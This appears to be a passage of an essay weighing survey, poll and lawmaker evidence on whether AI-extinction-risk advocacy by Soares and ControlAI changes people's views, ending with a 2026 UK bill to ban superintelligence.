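None of the 15 people in the first row lowered their estimates, as some should have if blunt warnings usually backfired with newcomers. But they had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before Soares spoke, 93% of the whole group already agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If all 40 had lowered their estimates, 46 people would have moved down and 29 up. It is very unlikely that all 40 did, since many of them probably went home, but someone who found the talk ridiculous would have had less reason to stay and fill in a form. Soares is also a co-author of the study, and some people may have felt pressure to give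 the answer he had just argued for.

### Agreement and understanding

The newcomers at Harvard also gained the most confidence in their estimates, an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the whole audience, people whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence too. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that they had gained clarity, but it could equally be a sign that Soares is a persuasive speaker. The self-described experts, presumably best able to judge both his arguments and Kestin's objections, didn't raise their estimates, though there were only ten of them. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%. The newcomers may have understood something that most researchers had missed, but nobody asked them to explain their reasoning.

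People who agree that extinction risk matters may favor different strategies. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with that year's statement on extinction risk, while only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. The statement's signers included heads of companies that were building the AI systems in question. Someone who agrees with it might want to ban superintelligence or might want a careful company to build it first, and the poll results don't show which.

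Conversations reveal misunderstandings that a rating scale would miss. One parliamentarian told ControlAI that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. Others assumed that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people. Another interrupted García Martínez halfway through to ask what a single lawmaker could do about the problem, and she now discusses practical steps earlier in the meeting. A long face-to-face meeting is an excellent way to convey a complicated idea by Vaughan's standards, but García Martínez still keeps her message simple because politicians have to be able to repeat it in their own words. A simple message helps them remember the warning but leaves less room to explain why one policy might be preferable to another.

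A researcher could measure understanding directly by returning a month after the briefing and asking people why a ban in one country might fail, which policies would address which dangers, and what the best objection is to the policy they favour. Comparing their answers with those of similar people not yet briefed would show whether they had learned more than a slogan.

Lawmakers' actions after signing give a rougher indication. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, proposed an amendment to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. He later introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. Supporting the bill meant taking a more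 definite position on strategy than ControlAI's original statement required, but the MPs and peers may have been reacting as much to that summer's AI incidents as to any briefing. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. The bill's second reading is due on 13 November 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says it is unlikely to get much further without government support.
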